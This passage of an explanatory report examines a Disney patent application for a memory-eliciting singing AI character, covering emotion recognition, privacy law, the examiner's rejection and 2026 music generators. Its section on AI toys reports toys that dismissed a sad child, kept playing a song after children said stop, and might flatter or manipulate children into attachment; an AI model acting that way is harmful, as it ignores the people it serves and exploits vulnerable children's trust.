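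The biggest drawback of Disney's approach is probably the work of writing its rules. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a leap to high C scores 0.9 or 0.7 for pride. Simple rules will often be wrong, since many cheerful songs are in minor keys, and listeners from different musical traditions may hear the same chord differently.

Emotional fit and musical sense can also conflict. In *Designing Emotionally Navigable Harmonic Spaces for Interactive Music Generation*, Pereira, Kyirong and colleagues investigate whether a computer can balance the two. Their system, MoodSwing, lets users draw a path across a map of emotions, arranged by how pleasant and how energetic they are, and generates chords to match. Disney's aptness score can combine mood and music theory in a single number, so a composer couldn't tell from a low score alone whether a chord was too gloomy or sounded wrong.

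Always choosing the highest score would also make the system repetitive, because Moss would produce the same progression whenever the opening, mood and rules were the same. Many music generators avoid this by making some choices at random, so that likely notes come up often but not always. Disney could do the same, but Moss would then sometimes choose a less suitable note.

Other software would also have to turn the chord progression into a song by adding a melody and words and generating Moss's singing. Suno or Udio would do all of that from one prompt, so either would be more practical for a toy that has to sing soon after Ana finishes her story. Disney's method makes more sense for live performance, because the software can choose each element during the show, whereas a finished recording can't change. For example, if the crowd fell silent during the second verse, Moss could sing the third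 over quieter, sadder chords.

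## 2024: publication, and the objections about privacy and reading emotions

The song application was published in April 2024. The first press account seems to have come a week later, on 2 May, when The Daily Upside (2024) covered it in Patent Drop, its newsletter about new patent applications. The writer, Nat Rubio-Licht, raised three objections. To work as intended, the system has to keep people's memories and draw conclusions about their feelings. Many of those people would be children, who are Disney's main audience. Software that recognises emotions also often fails to account for how complex feelings are and how differently people express them.

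The newsletter didn't cite any tests or studies. Researchers have since published some, and lawmakers have written rules that would apply to a toy like the one Disney described.

### What a memory gives away

Disney's promise not to retain details like age, gender or race would do little to keep people anonymous, because millions of people share any one combination of the three. A few ordinary facts that rarely occur together are much more likely to identify someone, and people's favourite memories contain many such facts.

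Suppose a girl tells Moss, the toy otter, "Grandma had lupus, so we sat on her porch in Elmford and she taught me the accordion." The software stores the grandmother, the illness, the town and the accordion, but leaves out the girl's age, gender and race. If Elmford has 6,000 residents and one person in 1,500 has lupus, about four people in the town have it, and perhaps two of them are grandmothers. A resident probably knows which one plays the accordion, and could then narrow the girl's identity to that woman's grandchildren.

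The record also contains some of the information Disney promised to leave out. The word "grandmother" indicates a person's gender and rough age, and the record includes a medical fact about her, although she never spoke to the toy or agreed to anything.

A filter could replace "Elmford" with "a small town" and "lupus" with "an illness", but it would have to spot every revealing detail in free speech, which is harder than leaving a field blank in a form. If it caught 95% of such details and a typical memory contained four, it would miss at least one in about 19% of memories (1 − 0.95⁴).

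The Daily Upside's objection is too strong in one respect, because Moss needs the girl's story only until the song ends. Disney would need a lasting record only if Moss asked about the accordion on the girl's next visit.

### Reading a mood from a voice

The Daily Upside doubted that software could reliably infer emotion from a description of a memory. Reading emotion from a voice, as in claim 3, is also hard, even for people.

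Much of the recent research uses MSP-Podcast, a collection of podcast clips from the University of Texas at Dallas. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) describes one release with 151,654 clips from more than 1,500 speakers. The clips total about 237 hours and average less than six seconds each. The speech is spontaneous, which makes it a better guide to a conversation with a toy than recordings made under controlled conditions.

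At least five people label each clip, according to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025). Each person chooses an emotion, and the majority's choice becomes the clip's label. They also rate the clip from one to seven on three scales: how negative or positive it sounds, how calm or active, and how weak or strong. The dataset records the average rating on each scale.

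A 2025 research competition used these clips to compare systems. *MATER* (2025), a paper on one of the entries, describes a test set of 3,200 clips divided equally among eight categories: anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. A program that guessed at random or always answered "happy" would be right 12.5% of the time, so a system could do four times as well as chance and still misclassify half the clips.

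A score on this test doesn't translate directly into a success rate for Moss. The test is harder than ordinary conversation in one way, because contempt counts as much as happiness, and few people tell a toy otter a contemptuous story. It is easier in another way, because the organisers leave out clips when the labellers can't agree on the emotion, whereas Moss would still have to respond to visitors whose feelings were hard to read.

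The categories also fit memories poorly. Neither pride nor nostalgia is among the eight, so a system trained on them would probably have to label Ana's skating lesson "happy". The rating scales allow finer distinctions but work poorly for mixed feelings. If three listeners hear a bittersweet story as sad and rate it 2, and two hear it as joyful and rate it 7, the average is 4, the middle of the scale, which matches none of their impressions.

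Podcasts also mostly feature adults talking to an audience, so a system that does well on them might do much worse with a tired six-year-old in a noisy shop.

Mistakes would matter most when the memory is about someone who has died. Suppose Ana laughs as she describes how Leo fell into the pond the winter before his death. The software detects the laugh and classifies the memory as happy, and Moss sings a bouncy song. The opposite mistake, a slow song for a cheerful memory, would only be a bit disappointing. If a busy character heard 500 memories a day, 30 of them about someone who had died, and misread one in five of those 30, six people a day would get a badly wrong song.

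Checking Ana's words would prevent some of these mistakes, because a program can choose a gentler mood when it finds "died" or "funeral". But even a perfect reading of her feelings wouldn't show what she wants to hear, since many people would like a cheerful song about a grandfather they miss. The simplest solution is for Moss to ask, "Should this be a quiet song or a happy one?" Asking is slightly less magical than guessing from her voice, but far more reliable.

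### Children and toys that remember them

Talking toys already make mistakes like these with young children. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a study in which researchers filmed 14 children with Gabbo, a soft toy that runs on generative AI, at children's centres in London. When a three-year-old said, "I'm sad," the toy misheard and answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot." It then suggested changing the subject. When a five-year-old told it "I love you," it replied with a reminder to follow the guidelines.

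The researchers worried that children might tell a toy about their feelings instead of telling an adult, and get no comfort from either. Most of the parents and educators still thought such toys could help children learn to communicate. The study can't show how often such failures happen, because the researchers kept it small so that they could watch each child closely.

A University of Washington study looked more directly at memory. For *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) held two sessions with eight children aged 6 to 11 in October 2025. The children played in small groups with Gabbo and two other toys made by Curio, which markets them as able to remember earlier conversations. Afterwards they finished comic strips about things that might go wrong. The researchers analysed about 262 minutes of video, the comics and the toys' conversation logs.

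The children began by treating the toys much as they would a new classmate, asking about names, birthdays and favourite colours. One girl hugged her toy when it said its favourite number was seven. But the toys repeatedly lost track of the conversation. When a girl asked for a story and then told the toy to continue, it either stayed silent or said, "What would you like to do today?" Frustrated children started calling the toys ugly and dumb. The toys stayed friendly whatever the children said, which encouraged some of the children to go further.

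One toy also failed to respond to repeated requests for a song, then played one the children disliked and kept playing when they told it to stop. They ended up shouting "go to sleep" while shaking and banging it. A child who hates Moss's song would need an easier way to stop it, especially if the song is about something private and other people are listening.

Several of the comics were about memory. In one, a toy repeats a child's secret in front of the family. One boy drew himself throwing the toy in the bin. A girl thought it should apologise, left it alone in the playroom and decided not to tell it any more secrets. In another comic, the toy has forgotten the child's friends and offers a paid plan that would extend its memory. One girl accepted the excuse but questioned whether she needed to pay $4.99 a month.

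The researchers wrote the opening of each comic, so the drawings show how children expect to react to a leaked secret, not that these toys leak secrets. The study included only eight children, all from a standing design team used to discussing technology with adults. Dangol and colleagues also point out that the children had little time with the three toys, which all came from one company. The study didn't compare a toy that remembers with one that forgets.

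Disney researchers had made that comparison years earlier. In *Persistent Memory in Repeated Child-Robot Conversations*, Leite, Pereira and Lehman (2017) had children talk several times with a robot called PIPER. One version kept nothing between conversations. Another referred back to things it had shared with the child. A third also expressed feelings and opinions of its own that fitted the information it had about the child, which is similar to Moss answering a story about skating with one about swimming.

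Older children showed more positive feeling when the robot remembered them, while younger children showed more when it didn't. Children who had met the third version were the most likely to call it their favourite and the most intelligent, especially if they were older. A character that remembers may therefore best suit an audience older than the usual buyer of a plush otter.

People outside Disney's age range also seem to like robots that remember past conversations. In *Not Forgotten* (2026), Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues gave this kind of memory to a humanoid robot head named Kim. Before each reply, the software searches for relevant earlier exchanges and adds them to the language model's instructions. In an online study, 43 people watched videos of the robot with and without this memory. They rated it about 0.6 standard deviations more sociable with the memory, which is usually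 considered a medium-sized effect. Ratings of warmth and trustworthiness rose by similar amounts.

Those viewers were watching someone else's conversation, so people who are remembered themselves might feel more pleasure or less. The rise in trust is also a risk, because people tend to confide more in someone they trust. In the University of Washington's account of the Curio study, Dangol gave parents a related warning that such toys could flatter children too much or manipulate them into attachment.

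*If My Toy Could Talk* noted in October 2026 that there is still little research on how children use these toys. Nobody appears to have tested the combination Disney described, a character that remembers a child and sings about those memories.

### US rules on children's data

The main US law on children's data is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which covers children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it through a rule that the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) updated for the first time since 2013. The changes took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them. The FTC then began enforcing them, as Bloomberg Government's *Companies Face New Enforcement Risks Under Kids’ Privacy Update* (2026) reported that day.

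The rule covers online services aimed at children and services whose operators know they are collecting a child's data. It would clearly cover an internet-connected otter for six-year-olds. A Disney app for whole families might count as having a "mixed audience", in which case Disney could ask users their age first and apply the protections only to those under 13.

A company normally needs a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child. The rule accepts several kinds of proof, including a signed form, a card payment, a video call with trained staff, and a photo ID that the company checks against the parent's face.

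A narrow exception lets a company record a child's voice without a parent's consent if it uses the recording only to respond to the child's specific request, collects no other personal information, doesn't share the recording and deletes it immediately afterwards. "Moss, sing me a song" would fit. The girl's story about her grandmother is a harder case, because Moss asked for it. If she included her full name and address, the toy would also be collecting other personal information. If Moss saved the detail about the accordion for her next visit, it would be using what she said for a second purpose, so Disney would need a parent's consent.

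Even with consent, Disney couldn't keep the story forever. The rule bans indefinite retention of children's data and requires a written policy with a deadline for deletion, though it doesn't set a number of days. Disney could perhaps justify keeping a memory for two years if families typically return to a park that often, but it would struggle to justify keeping one in case a child comes back as an adult. Parents can also ask to see what the company holds about their child and have it deleted.

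Children's stories would be valuable for improving the model that predicts memory features. But in its commentary on the new COPPA rule, the FTC calls for consent before a company uses children's data to train AI, according to Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025).

The rule does less about inferred feelings, which were central to The Daily Upside's first objection. The definition of personal information now includes voiceprints, according to BBB National Programs' *Reminder*. But Mondaq's *The FTC's Updated COPPA Rule* reports that the FTC dropped a broader proposal to add "data derived from voice data". A recording of a sad child is therefore personal information, but the label "sad" that software derives from it is not itself a biometric identifier.

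In September 2025, the Justice Department filed a complaint alleging that Disney had violated COPPA by failing to label some of its YouTube videos as made for children. According to the FTC, this allowed YouTube to collect data from viewers under 13 and use it for targeted advertising without their parents' consent. Disney agreed to pay $10 million, and a federal judge approved the settlement in December 2025. A Disney spokesperson said that the case concerned only videos on YouTube, not any platform that Disney owns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Disney agrees to pay $10 million for allegedly violating children’s privacy*.

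The case had nothing to do with toys, voices or stored memories, so it is weak evidence of how Disney would treat them. But the order requires two Disney companies, named in the Justice Department's *Disney Agrees to $10M Civil Penalty and Injunction* as Disney Worldwide Services and Disney Entertainment Operations, to follow the COPPA rule. If either company ran the singing otter and mishandled children's data, it could be violating a court order as well as the rule.

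### Bans on AI toys, and the EU's rules on emotion

A parent's consent may not be enough in New York. The state has banned toys with built-in AI chatbots, including stuffed animals, dolls and robots that use the internet to talk with children, according to TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026). Moss fits that description almost exactly. California is preparing to pause sales of AI chatbot toys for children under 16 from 1 January 2027, according to *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards* (2026) on toynews-online.biz, a blog and a less reliable source.

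Because of these laws, the form of Disney's character matters more than it did in 2023. The application treats a toy, an app and an animatronic figure as interchangeable, but a ban on selling toys probably wouldn't affect a figure that stays in a theme park. A phone app isn't a toy in the usual sense either, though general chatbot laws might cover it.

The European Union's AI Act regulates emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. That data can include the sound of a voice, so the definition covers the version in Disney's claim 3, which analyzes the user's prosody, but not software that infers a mood from a typed story.

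The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, so a Moss that listened for sadness in a classroom would be illegal. The Act would allow one at Disneyland Paris but class it as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, technical documentation and human oversight.

Those duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new date for this group of high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The delay doesn't affect the ban in schools and workplaces, which has applied since February 2025. It also doesn't remove a separate duty to tell people when a system is reading their emotions.

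### Ways to keep less

Disney could avoid many of the privacy problems by processing everything inside the toy. The girl's voice would never reach a company server, so a breach there couldn't expose it, and COPPA might not apply if nothing she said went online. The toy would need a more powerful processor, which would make it more expensive. It could also end up in a charity shop with what she said about her grandmother's illness still in its memory, so it would need a reset button that fully erased its data.

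Even if the toy processes speech privately, its phone app could undo much of that protection by tracking the family. In June 2026, *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users* (Amir, 2026) reported that apps for AI toys were collecting personal data and might have more permissions than they should.

Consent would be easier to arrange at a theme park than at home. Parents often buy tickets by card, and a card payment is one way for a parent to give verifiable consent under COPPA. During the purchase, Disney could ask whether the characters may remember a child until the end of the visit. Disney already promises in its *Children's Online Privacy Policy* not to require more information from a child than an activity reasonably needs, so a family that refused should still get a song. None of this would cover the grandmother, because the girl can't consent on her behalf to sharing her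 illness.

Deleting the memory as soon as the song ends would protect her too. The family would lose less than it seems, because they could still keep the song. In the system that Disney claimed, the song draws on the character's own past. The family could keep a recording of Moss singing about Aunt Fern and the lake on a phone for years without revealing anything about lupus, Elmford or the accordion.

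## 2025: why the patent examiner rejected the claims

On 14 November 2025, the examiner Hien Duong rejected all 20 claims in Kennedy and colleagues' song application on three grounds. This was the patent office's first decision on the case, 32 months after Disney filed it.

| Ground | Claims | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract idea (section 101 of the patent statute) | All 20 | A person could do the core steps by thinking, and the computer parts are generic |
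| Obviousness (section 103) | All 20 | A skilled person could have combined earlier documents to get the same system |
| Double patenting | 12 of the 20 | The claims are too close to those of Disney's conversation application |

Duong also objected that the abstract had 152 words, two over the limit.

Duong didn't raise two common objections, sections 102 and 112. Section 102 applies when a single earlier document contains the whole invention, but even the broadest claim took at least two documents to reject. Section 112 covers unclear claims and inadequate descriptions. Because Duong didn't use it, the missing rules for matching memories and choosing notes didn't count against Disney directly, though they weakened its position on the first ground for rejection.

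### Songwriting as a mental process

US law allows patents on machines and processes, but the courts exclude abstract ideas, because a patent on one could stop others from using a basic tool of thought. Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025) explains the two-step test that judges have applied since the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank*. They first decide whether a claim is directed to something ineligible, such as an abstract idea. If it is, they check whether anything else in the claim adds an inventive concept, and running the idea on an ordinary computer isn't enough.

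The patent office counts "mental processes" as abstract ideas. Duong put three steps of claim 1 in that group: identifying the character's matching memories, determining the mood and producing the composition. A person could do all three without a computer. For example, a songwriter could sit beside Moss, the toy otter, with three index cards that each describe one of Moss's memories. When Ana talks about her skating lesson, the songwriter could pick out the card about swimming, write "proud" on a sheet of paper and compose two lines about Aunt Fern.

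Duong thought the rest of claim 1 added nothing significant. Asking Ana for a memory and giving the song to Moss were "simply data gathering steps". Predicting the memory's features with a trained model only used a computer as a tool, and the processor, storage and model were generic.

Duong rejected the narrower claims for similar reasons. In claim 3, Duong treated judging a mood from prosody as another mental process, and people do often judge each other's moods from their voices. Duong considered making the character perform the song, using a large language model and storing memories in a graph to be merely instructions to use a computer.

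Duong's reasoning is weakest on claims 6 and 7. Duong described music, choreography, poems and lyrics as data gathering, although they are what the system produces. Disney could also challenge the finding that eliciting a memory through an AI character was routine in the industry. Under office guidance, examiners should support such findings, for example with a court decision or a publication, but Duong cited only the office's manual. An examiner could fix both weaknesses in a second office action, so Disney would still need a good argument about the invention itself.

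### Two decisions on AI patents

That argument had become harder to make seven months earlier, on 18 April 2025, when the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, decided *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*. Recentive had sued Fox over four patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and draw up "network maps", which determine what each television channel shows in each market, as IP Update explains.

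The court ruled against Recentive, holding that a company can't get a patent just for "the application of generic machine learning to new data environments" (quoted in Winston & Strawn's *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, 2025). The company has to disclose an improvement to the machine learning.

Claim 1 of the song application has the same weakness, because it requires a trained machine-learning model but gives no details of how the model works. According to Sheppard Mullin's *Not A Categorical Ban*, the description in one of Recentive's patents similarly allowed any suitable machine-learning technique. Disney applies machine learning to a new data environment, people's favourite memories, whereas Recentive applied it to television schedules.

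The court also held that repeated training and adjustment are inherent in machine learning, so they don't make an invention patentable, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Federal Circuit*. Disney would have an even weaker argument based on training, because none of its 20 claims includes a training step.

In the Recentive ruling, the judges acknowledged that machine learning may lead to patentable improvements in technology. They also relied heavily on Recentive's concessions, as AGG's *Federal Circuit Delivers Blow to AI-Based Patents in Precedential Decision* points out, so a company that concedes less might do better.

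A patent office decision from the same year, *Ex parte Desjardins*, was more encouraging for applicants. It concerned a Google DeepMind application on training a model to do new tasks without losing its ability to do old ones. In September 2025, a review panel that included the office's director, John Squires, threw out an abstract-idea rejection because the method improved how the model worked. The office made the decision precedential on 4 November, which made it binding on examiners ten days before Duong rejected Disney's claims. Duong mentions neither case in the office action.

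Disney's claims are much closer to Recentive's than to DeepMind's. Choosing a better subject for a song may make AI music less off-putting, but that artistic improvement doesn't make a model learn better or a computer run faster.

Disney's best reply would probably combine the graphs of claim 10 with the performance in claim 4. Disney could argue that graphs make the computer's search more accurate, because they separate memories that a search using a plain list of features would confuse, and that making a robotic otter sing is not a mental process.

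An older case, *McRO v. Bandai* (2016), offers some support. The Federal Circuit held that patents on automatically animating the lips and faces of talking characters were eligible. Animators had long done this work by hand, but the claims set out specific rules that let a computer do it differently.

Disney's claims have no such rules. Claim 10 requires comparing two graphs but doesn't specify how to score a partial match. Disney could add a scoring rule only if the 2023 description already included one, because an applicant can't add new material after filing. The aptness scores in Disney's sequence application are closer to what persuaded the court in *McRO*, but Disney could add them only if the 2023 description included them. Each added detail would also make the patent easier to avoid. A competitor could use a different scoring rule or put the character on a screen.

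### The earlier documents

An invention can be new and still be too obvious to patent. An examiner may combine several earlier documents to show obviousness, but must explain why a skilled person would have combined them.

Duong relied mainly on *Automatic Song Generation* (2020), a Microsoft application cited in the office action as "Luan" after its first-named inventor, Jian Luan. The patent office granted it in January 2021 as *Automatic song generation* (Luan, Liao and colleagues, 2021).

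Microsoft's software uses a picture, some words, a recording or a video to infer what kind of song the user wants. In the main example, it finds several faces in a photo, estimates each person's age and gender, and classifies the group as a family. It also detects that they look happy and are outdoors, then infers that the user wants a song celebrating the family's happiness.

The software can find lyrics in a collection tagged by theme and emotion, or generate new ones with a neural network. It can create the tune by joining fragments of existing melodies, choosing ones that fit the words and lead smoothly into each other. It can then sing the song, including in the voice of a person whose speech the user has recorded. These musical steps are much more detailed than anything in Disney's claims. The patent's main classification is G10H, the musical-instrument class missing from Disney's song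 application.

The second document was Mishra, US patent 10,713,289, which Duong cited for its knowledge graph. Duong matched the two documents to claim 1 as follows.

| Part of claim 1 | What Duong cited |
|---|---|
| A computer with a trained model | Microsoft's computer and its neural network for writing lyrics |
| The character's store of memories | Mishra's knowledge graph |
| Elicit a reminiscence | The picture a user gives to Microsoft's software |
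| Predict the features of the user's memory | The conclusion that the user wants a song about a happy family |
| Identify the character's matching memories | Generating lyrics based on what the user wants |
| Determine the mood | Comparing the wanted theme and emotion with the tags on existing lyrics |
| Produce the composition and provide it to the character | The same comparison, followed by selecting the matching lyrics |

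The prior art matches the claims well on understanding the user and setting a mood. It also matches claim 3 well, because *Automatic Song Generation* describes analysing the sound of speech to detect emotion. Adding prosody to claim 1 would therefore do little to help Disney.

Microsoft's description is a much worse match for the character. It uses the word "characters" to mean the people in a photo or recording. The user supplies the input through ordinary equipment such as a keyboard or camera, and no character with a personality asks for a memory. A family photo might count as a reminiscence, since it records a past event, but uploading one is quite different from answering an otter character that asks about your favourite memory.

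An examiner may read a claim broadly, but the reading must be consistent with the applicant's description. A song-generating program with an upload button doesn't fit Disney's definition of an AI character, which requires a personality.

Mishra doesn't supply what's missing either, at least in the passage Duong cites. Its graph holds facts about people, places and things, and Duong doesn't identify any character whose past they describe. Combining the two documents would give Microsoft's song generator a store of general facts, but Disney's claim requires something closer to a record of a character's own past.

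Duong is also inconsistent about which part of the earlier work corresponds to the character's memories. For claim 1, Duong accepts that Microsoft's application has no store of memories and relies on Mishra for one. But for claim 2, which covers who or what wrote the memories, Duong cites Microsoft's collection of existing lyrics, which aren't Moss's memories. Duong's reason for combining the documents, "to improve user's experience", is also weak because it would justify combining almost any two consumer products.

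Disney therefore had a good answer to the rejection as Duong wrote it. A more thorough search could produce a stronger rejection, possibly based on Disney's own research. Leite and colleagues' 2017 paper on PIPER described a robot with a memory of each child and opinions of its own. Inventors get only a one-year grace period for their own publications, so an examiner could use that paper against Disney. PIPER combined with Microsoft's song generator would come much closer to Moss than Mishra does, though Disney could still argue that a robot with opinions isn't the same as one with a stored past.

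Claims 8 and 18 needed a third document because neither of the first two described a large language model. Duong added Leary, US application 2024/0095463, which describes using one such model for many language tasks without retraining it. Judging from its number, Leary was published in 2024, after Disney filed, so it counts as prior art only if its effective date is earlier than Disney's. The dates could be close if Disney's application goes back to a provisional from October 2022. Even if Disney got Leary excluded, Duong could easily find a replacement, because language models were writing poems well before October 2022.

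Microsoft's patent could help Disney in one way. The office granted it seven years after *Alice*, so at least one examiner had decided that a method of turning a user's input into a song was more than an abstract idea. Duong didn't have to follow that decision, though, and the grant came before *Recentive*.

Microsoft's patent could also be a problem if Disney built the system, because owning a patent doesn't entitle a company to use its invention if someone else's patent also covers it. A singing Moss that worked out what Ana wanted, wrote lyrics and then fitted a melody to them would follow the method in Microsoft's published claim 1. Disney might need a licence from Microsoft or a different way of making the song, depending on how much narrower the granted claims are.

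### The overlap with the conversation application

Double patenting means getting two patents on essentially the same invention. Without a rule against it, a company could patent small variations one after another to keep its rights for longer than the law allows. It could also sell the patents to different buyers, who could each sue the same competitor.

Duong found 12 of the song application's claims too similar to claims in the conversation application. The two systems share most of their components, but Duong wrote that every element of the 12 claims appears in the other application. That is wrong for claim 1, because the conversation claims have no mood modifier or creative composition. The rejection could still stand, because the law also forbids patenting obvious variations, but Duong would have to explain why a song is an obvious variation on a spoken reply.

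The list of rejected claims is also odd. It includes claim 8, in which a large language model writes a poem or lyrics, but omits claim 7, which covers a poem or lyrics written by any means. Claim 7 covers everything in claim 8, so if claim 8 is too close to the conversation application, claim 7 must be too.

Disney could file a *terminal disclaimer* instead of winning this argument, an option Duong explained in the office action. In this short signed document, the owner agrees that the new patent will expire no later than the other one, and agrees to enforce it only while the same company owns both. These terms remove both dangers.

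Disney would probably lose little by filing a terminal disclaimer. Both applications have the same filing date, so the normal 20-year terms of any resulting patents would end together, in March 2043. However, US law generally adds a day to a patent's term for each day beyond 14 months that the office takes to send its first decision. Duong's decision came 554 days after that point, so a song patent might last about a year and a half longer, into 2044. With the disclaimer, Disney would give up any of that extra time that ran past the end of the conversation patent.

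### Disney's deadline and what came after it

Disney normally had three months to reply without a fee, and could pay to extend that to the legal maximum of six months, which ended on 14 May 2026. If it missed that date, the patent office would treat the application as abandoned. On 19 April, Prosecution Insights still showed the November rejection as the latest event. Disney may not have replied by then, or its reply may have been too recent to appear.

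An interview with the examiner would have been a sensible next step. Prosecution Insights estimates a 98% chance of a grant in Duong's cases when the applicant has an interview, compared with 75% overall. Interviews probably don't explain the whole difference, because applicants are more likely to ask for one when they think an agreement is close. The site also puts the median time from filing to grant at three years and one month, which would have meant a grant in April 2026 for the song application.

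The song application's current status is unconfirmed. The best evidence that Disney overcame the rejection is still the shared-memories patent in Nebula's list, granted on 8 September 2026. If that patent came from the song application and Disney took the full six months to reply, Duong would have had to approve the claims and Disney would have had to pay the final fee within 117 days of the reply. That is fast but possible, especially if Disney and Duong had already agreed on new wording in an interview.

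If the document that the office published on 22 October 2026 is a continuation of the song application, Disney very likely met the May deadline. A company can file a continuation only while the earlier application is still pending. The office usually takes about four months to publish one, so Disney would probably have filed this one in June or July.

Any resulting patent probably has a longer claim 1 than the 2023 version, since applicants seldom overcome both an abstract-idea rejection and an obviousness rejection without adding details. Those details would matter a lot in practice. For example, if Disney had to limit the claim to a physical robot that performs the song, a rival could offer the same experience in a phone app without infringing it.

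## By 2026: what song generators can do with a memory

Anyone with a phone can now turn a memory into a song without an animated character. Google added music generation to Gemini, its AI assistant, in February 2026. *A new way to express yourself*, Google's announcement, suggested that users describe a memory, and one sample request was for a cheerful Afrobeat track about a mother's home-cooked plantains. Gemini would write the lyrics and generate the vocals and accompaniment. By then, Disney's 2023 complaint that AI had "only crude ability" to imitate traditional music was out of date.

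### From a sentence to a sung track

Suppose Ana types, "Make a proud, bouncy folk song about my grandfather Leo teaching me to skate on the pond behind his house." According to Google's developer guide, *Generate music with Lyria 3.5*, safety filters first check what she typed. They block requests for a particular artist's voice, for example. The music model, Lyria 3.5, then plans the song's structure, such as two verses, a chorus and a bridge, before it generates the sound. Ana gets back the lyrics and a finished stereo recording, with an inaudible watermark that identifies it as made by Google's AI.

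The recording contains 44,100 measurements of the sound wave per second for each of its two channels, or about 10.6 million numbers for a two-minute song. Google's guide doesn't explain how the model produces them. Meta's MusicGen uses one common method, which compresses each second of music into about 200 codes. MusicGen predicts the codes a few at a time from the text description and the codes it has already produced, and a second program expands them into sound. This process generates melody, harmony and instruments together, so it has no stage like the one in Disney's sequence application where software scores a single note for pride.

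*Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) describes the move from written notes to audio as a major technical leap. The song application's claims don't include this audio step.

Ana could upload photos of the pond instead of a description, an approach Microsoft's song patent had already described. Lyria accepts up to ten images. She could also write her own lyrics or specify when the guitar comes in.

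Google's service improved quickly during 2026. Gemini's first tracks lasted 30 seconds, but Lyria 3 Pro raised the limit to three minutes in March (Google, 2026, *Create longer musical tracks in the Gemini app with Lyria 3 Pro*). Lyria 3.5 reached all Gemini users on 4 September (Constantin, 2026, *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user*). The app now has templates for people who don't know where to start (McNeal, 2026, *Gemini hands Lyria 3.5 the mic*).

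Suno released its own new models five days later. *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) lists text, voice memos, images and video as starting points for a song, and one sample request combines a picture, a recording and "my journal entry". The smallest model, v6-mini, is available to everyone, while the flagship requires a subscription. *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suno trained the new models on licensed music from companies including Warner and BMG, and that it is retiring its older models under a legal settlement with Warner.

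The most useful new feature in v6 for a song about someone's life may be changing one word without altering the rest. If the song wrongly called Ana's grandfather "Theo", she could correct the name and keep the tune. Lyria 3.5 doesn't support this kind of editing. Ana would have to send a corrected request and accept a new song, because even identical requests can produce different results.

### Can listeners hear the difference?

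Most people can't reliably tell AI songs from human ones, though they do better when comparing two similar songs. The most careful test, *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025), analyzed answers from 308 listeners. Each listener heard four pairs of songs, one made with Suno and one by an independent human artist, and was asked which was AI. When the songs were paired at random, listeners who picked one of the two were right 53% of the time, statistically no better than guessing. When the two songs sounded alike, they were right 66% of the time, or 75% if the songs had lyrics.

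Similar songs were easier to tell apart, probably because signs of AI, such as a robotic voice, are harder to notice when two songs differ in many other ways, as a metal track and a pop song do. Listeners often mentioned the vocals when they explained their choices, and people who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better than beginners.

Those percentages also overstate how well listeners did, because they leave out the 43% of answers in which people decided that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. With those answers included, listeners identified the AI song only about a third of the time. On the other hand, the Suno songs came from a forum where users share their work, and people probably share their better attempts.

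*Melody or Machine* (2025) asked people which of two songs sounded more realistic. The researchers turned the votes into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Several sets of AI songs ranked above the human ones. A new set of Udio songs scored 1093, against 887 for Udio songs from an earlier benchmark. By the standard Elo formula, that gap means listeners would pick the newer Udio song about 77% of the time.

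The largest test has the most dramatic result and is the hardest to interpret. In November 2025, the streaming service Deezer published a survey in which 9,000 people in eight countries heard two AI songs and one human song. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 97% couldn't tell the difference. But random guessing would label all three songs correctly 12.5% of the time, and only 3% of listeners passed. Either the songs misled people or Deezer counted unsure answers as failures. With only three songs, a different selection could have produced a very different figure.

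All three tests predate Suno v6 and Lyria 3.5, so they probably understate how convincing the current models are.

Moss has little need to pass for human, though, since nobody expects an otter to sound like a person. A song that passes for human can also be dull, and *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) warns that tests of this kind confuse being indistinguishable from a human with artistic success. Listener preference is closer to what Disney cares about, and the evidence on preference also favours AI. Figueiredo and colleagues describe an earlier study by Grötschla and colleagues in which listeners generally preferred AI songs to similar ones by independent artists.

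Many people still dislike the idea of AI music. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 54% of respondents expected AI to lead to more low-quality, generic music on streaming services (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). The share of Americans who considered AI a valuable tool for musicians fell 17 points in a year, to 37%. AI music may therefore still be "off-putting", as Disney put it in 2023, but more because of what people think of it than how it sounds.

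### Many uploads, few listeners

Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by October 2026, more than half of all new music on peak days, but these tracks accounted for only 1–3% of streams. Wendel reports that up to 85% of AI-track streams in 2025 were fraudulent, usually attempts to collect royalties. If that rate still held, genuine plays of AI music would be less than half a percent of all streams.

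Deezer removes AI tracks from its recommendations, so most users would never come across the 90,000 songs a day and can't be said to have rejected them. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies, which gives it a reason to emphasise the problem.

Even so, in October 2026, nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services already had at least one AI track in their playlists, while 74% of streaming users in Deezer's survey believed they had none. A small share of AI songs could produce that 57%, since one track is enough to count. If 1% of the songs people saved were AI, and they were spread randomly, 63% of 100-song collections would contain at least one.

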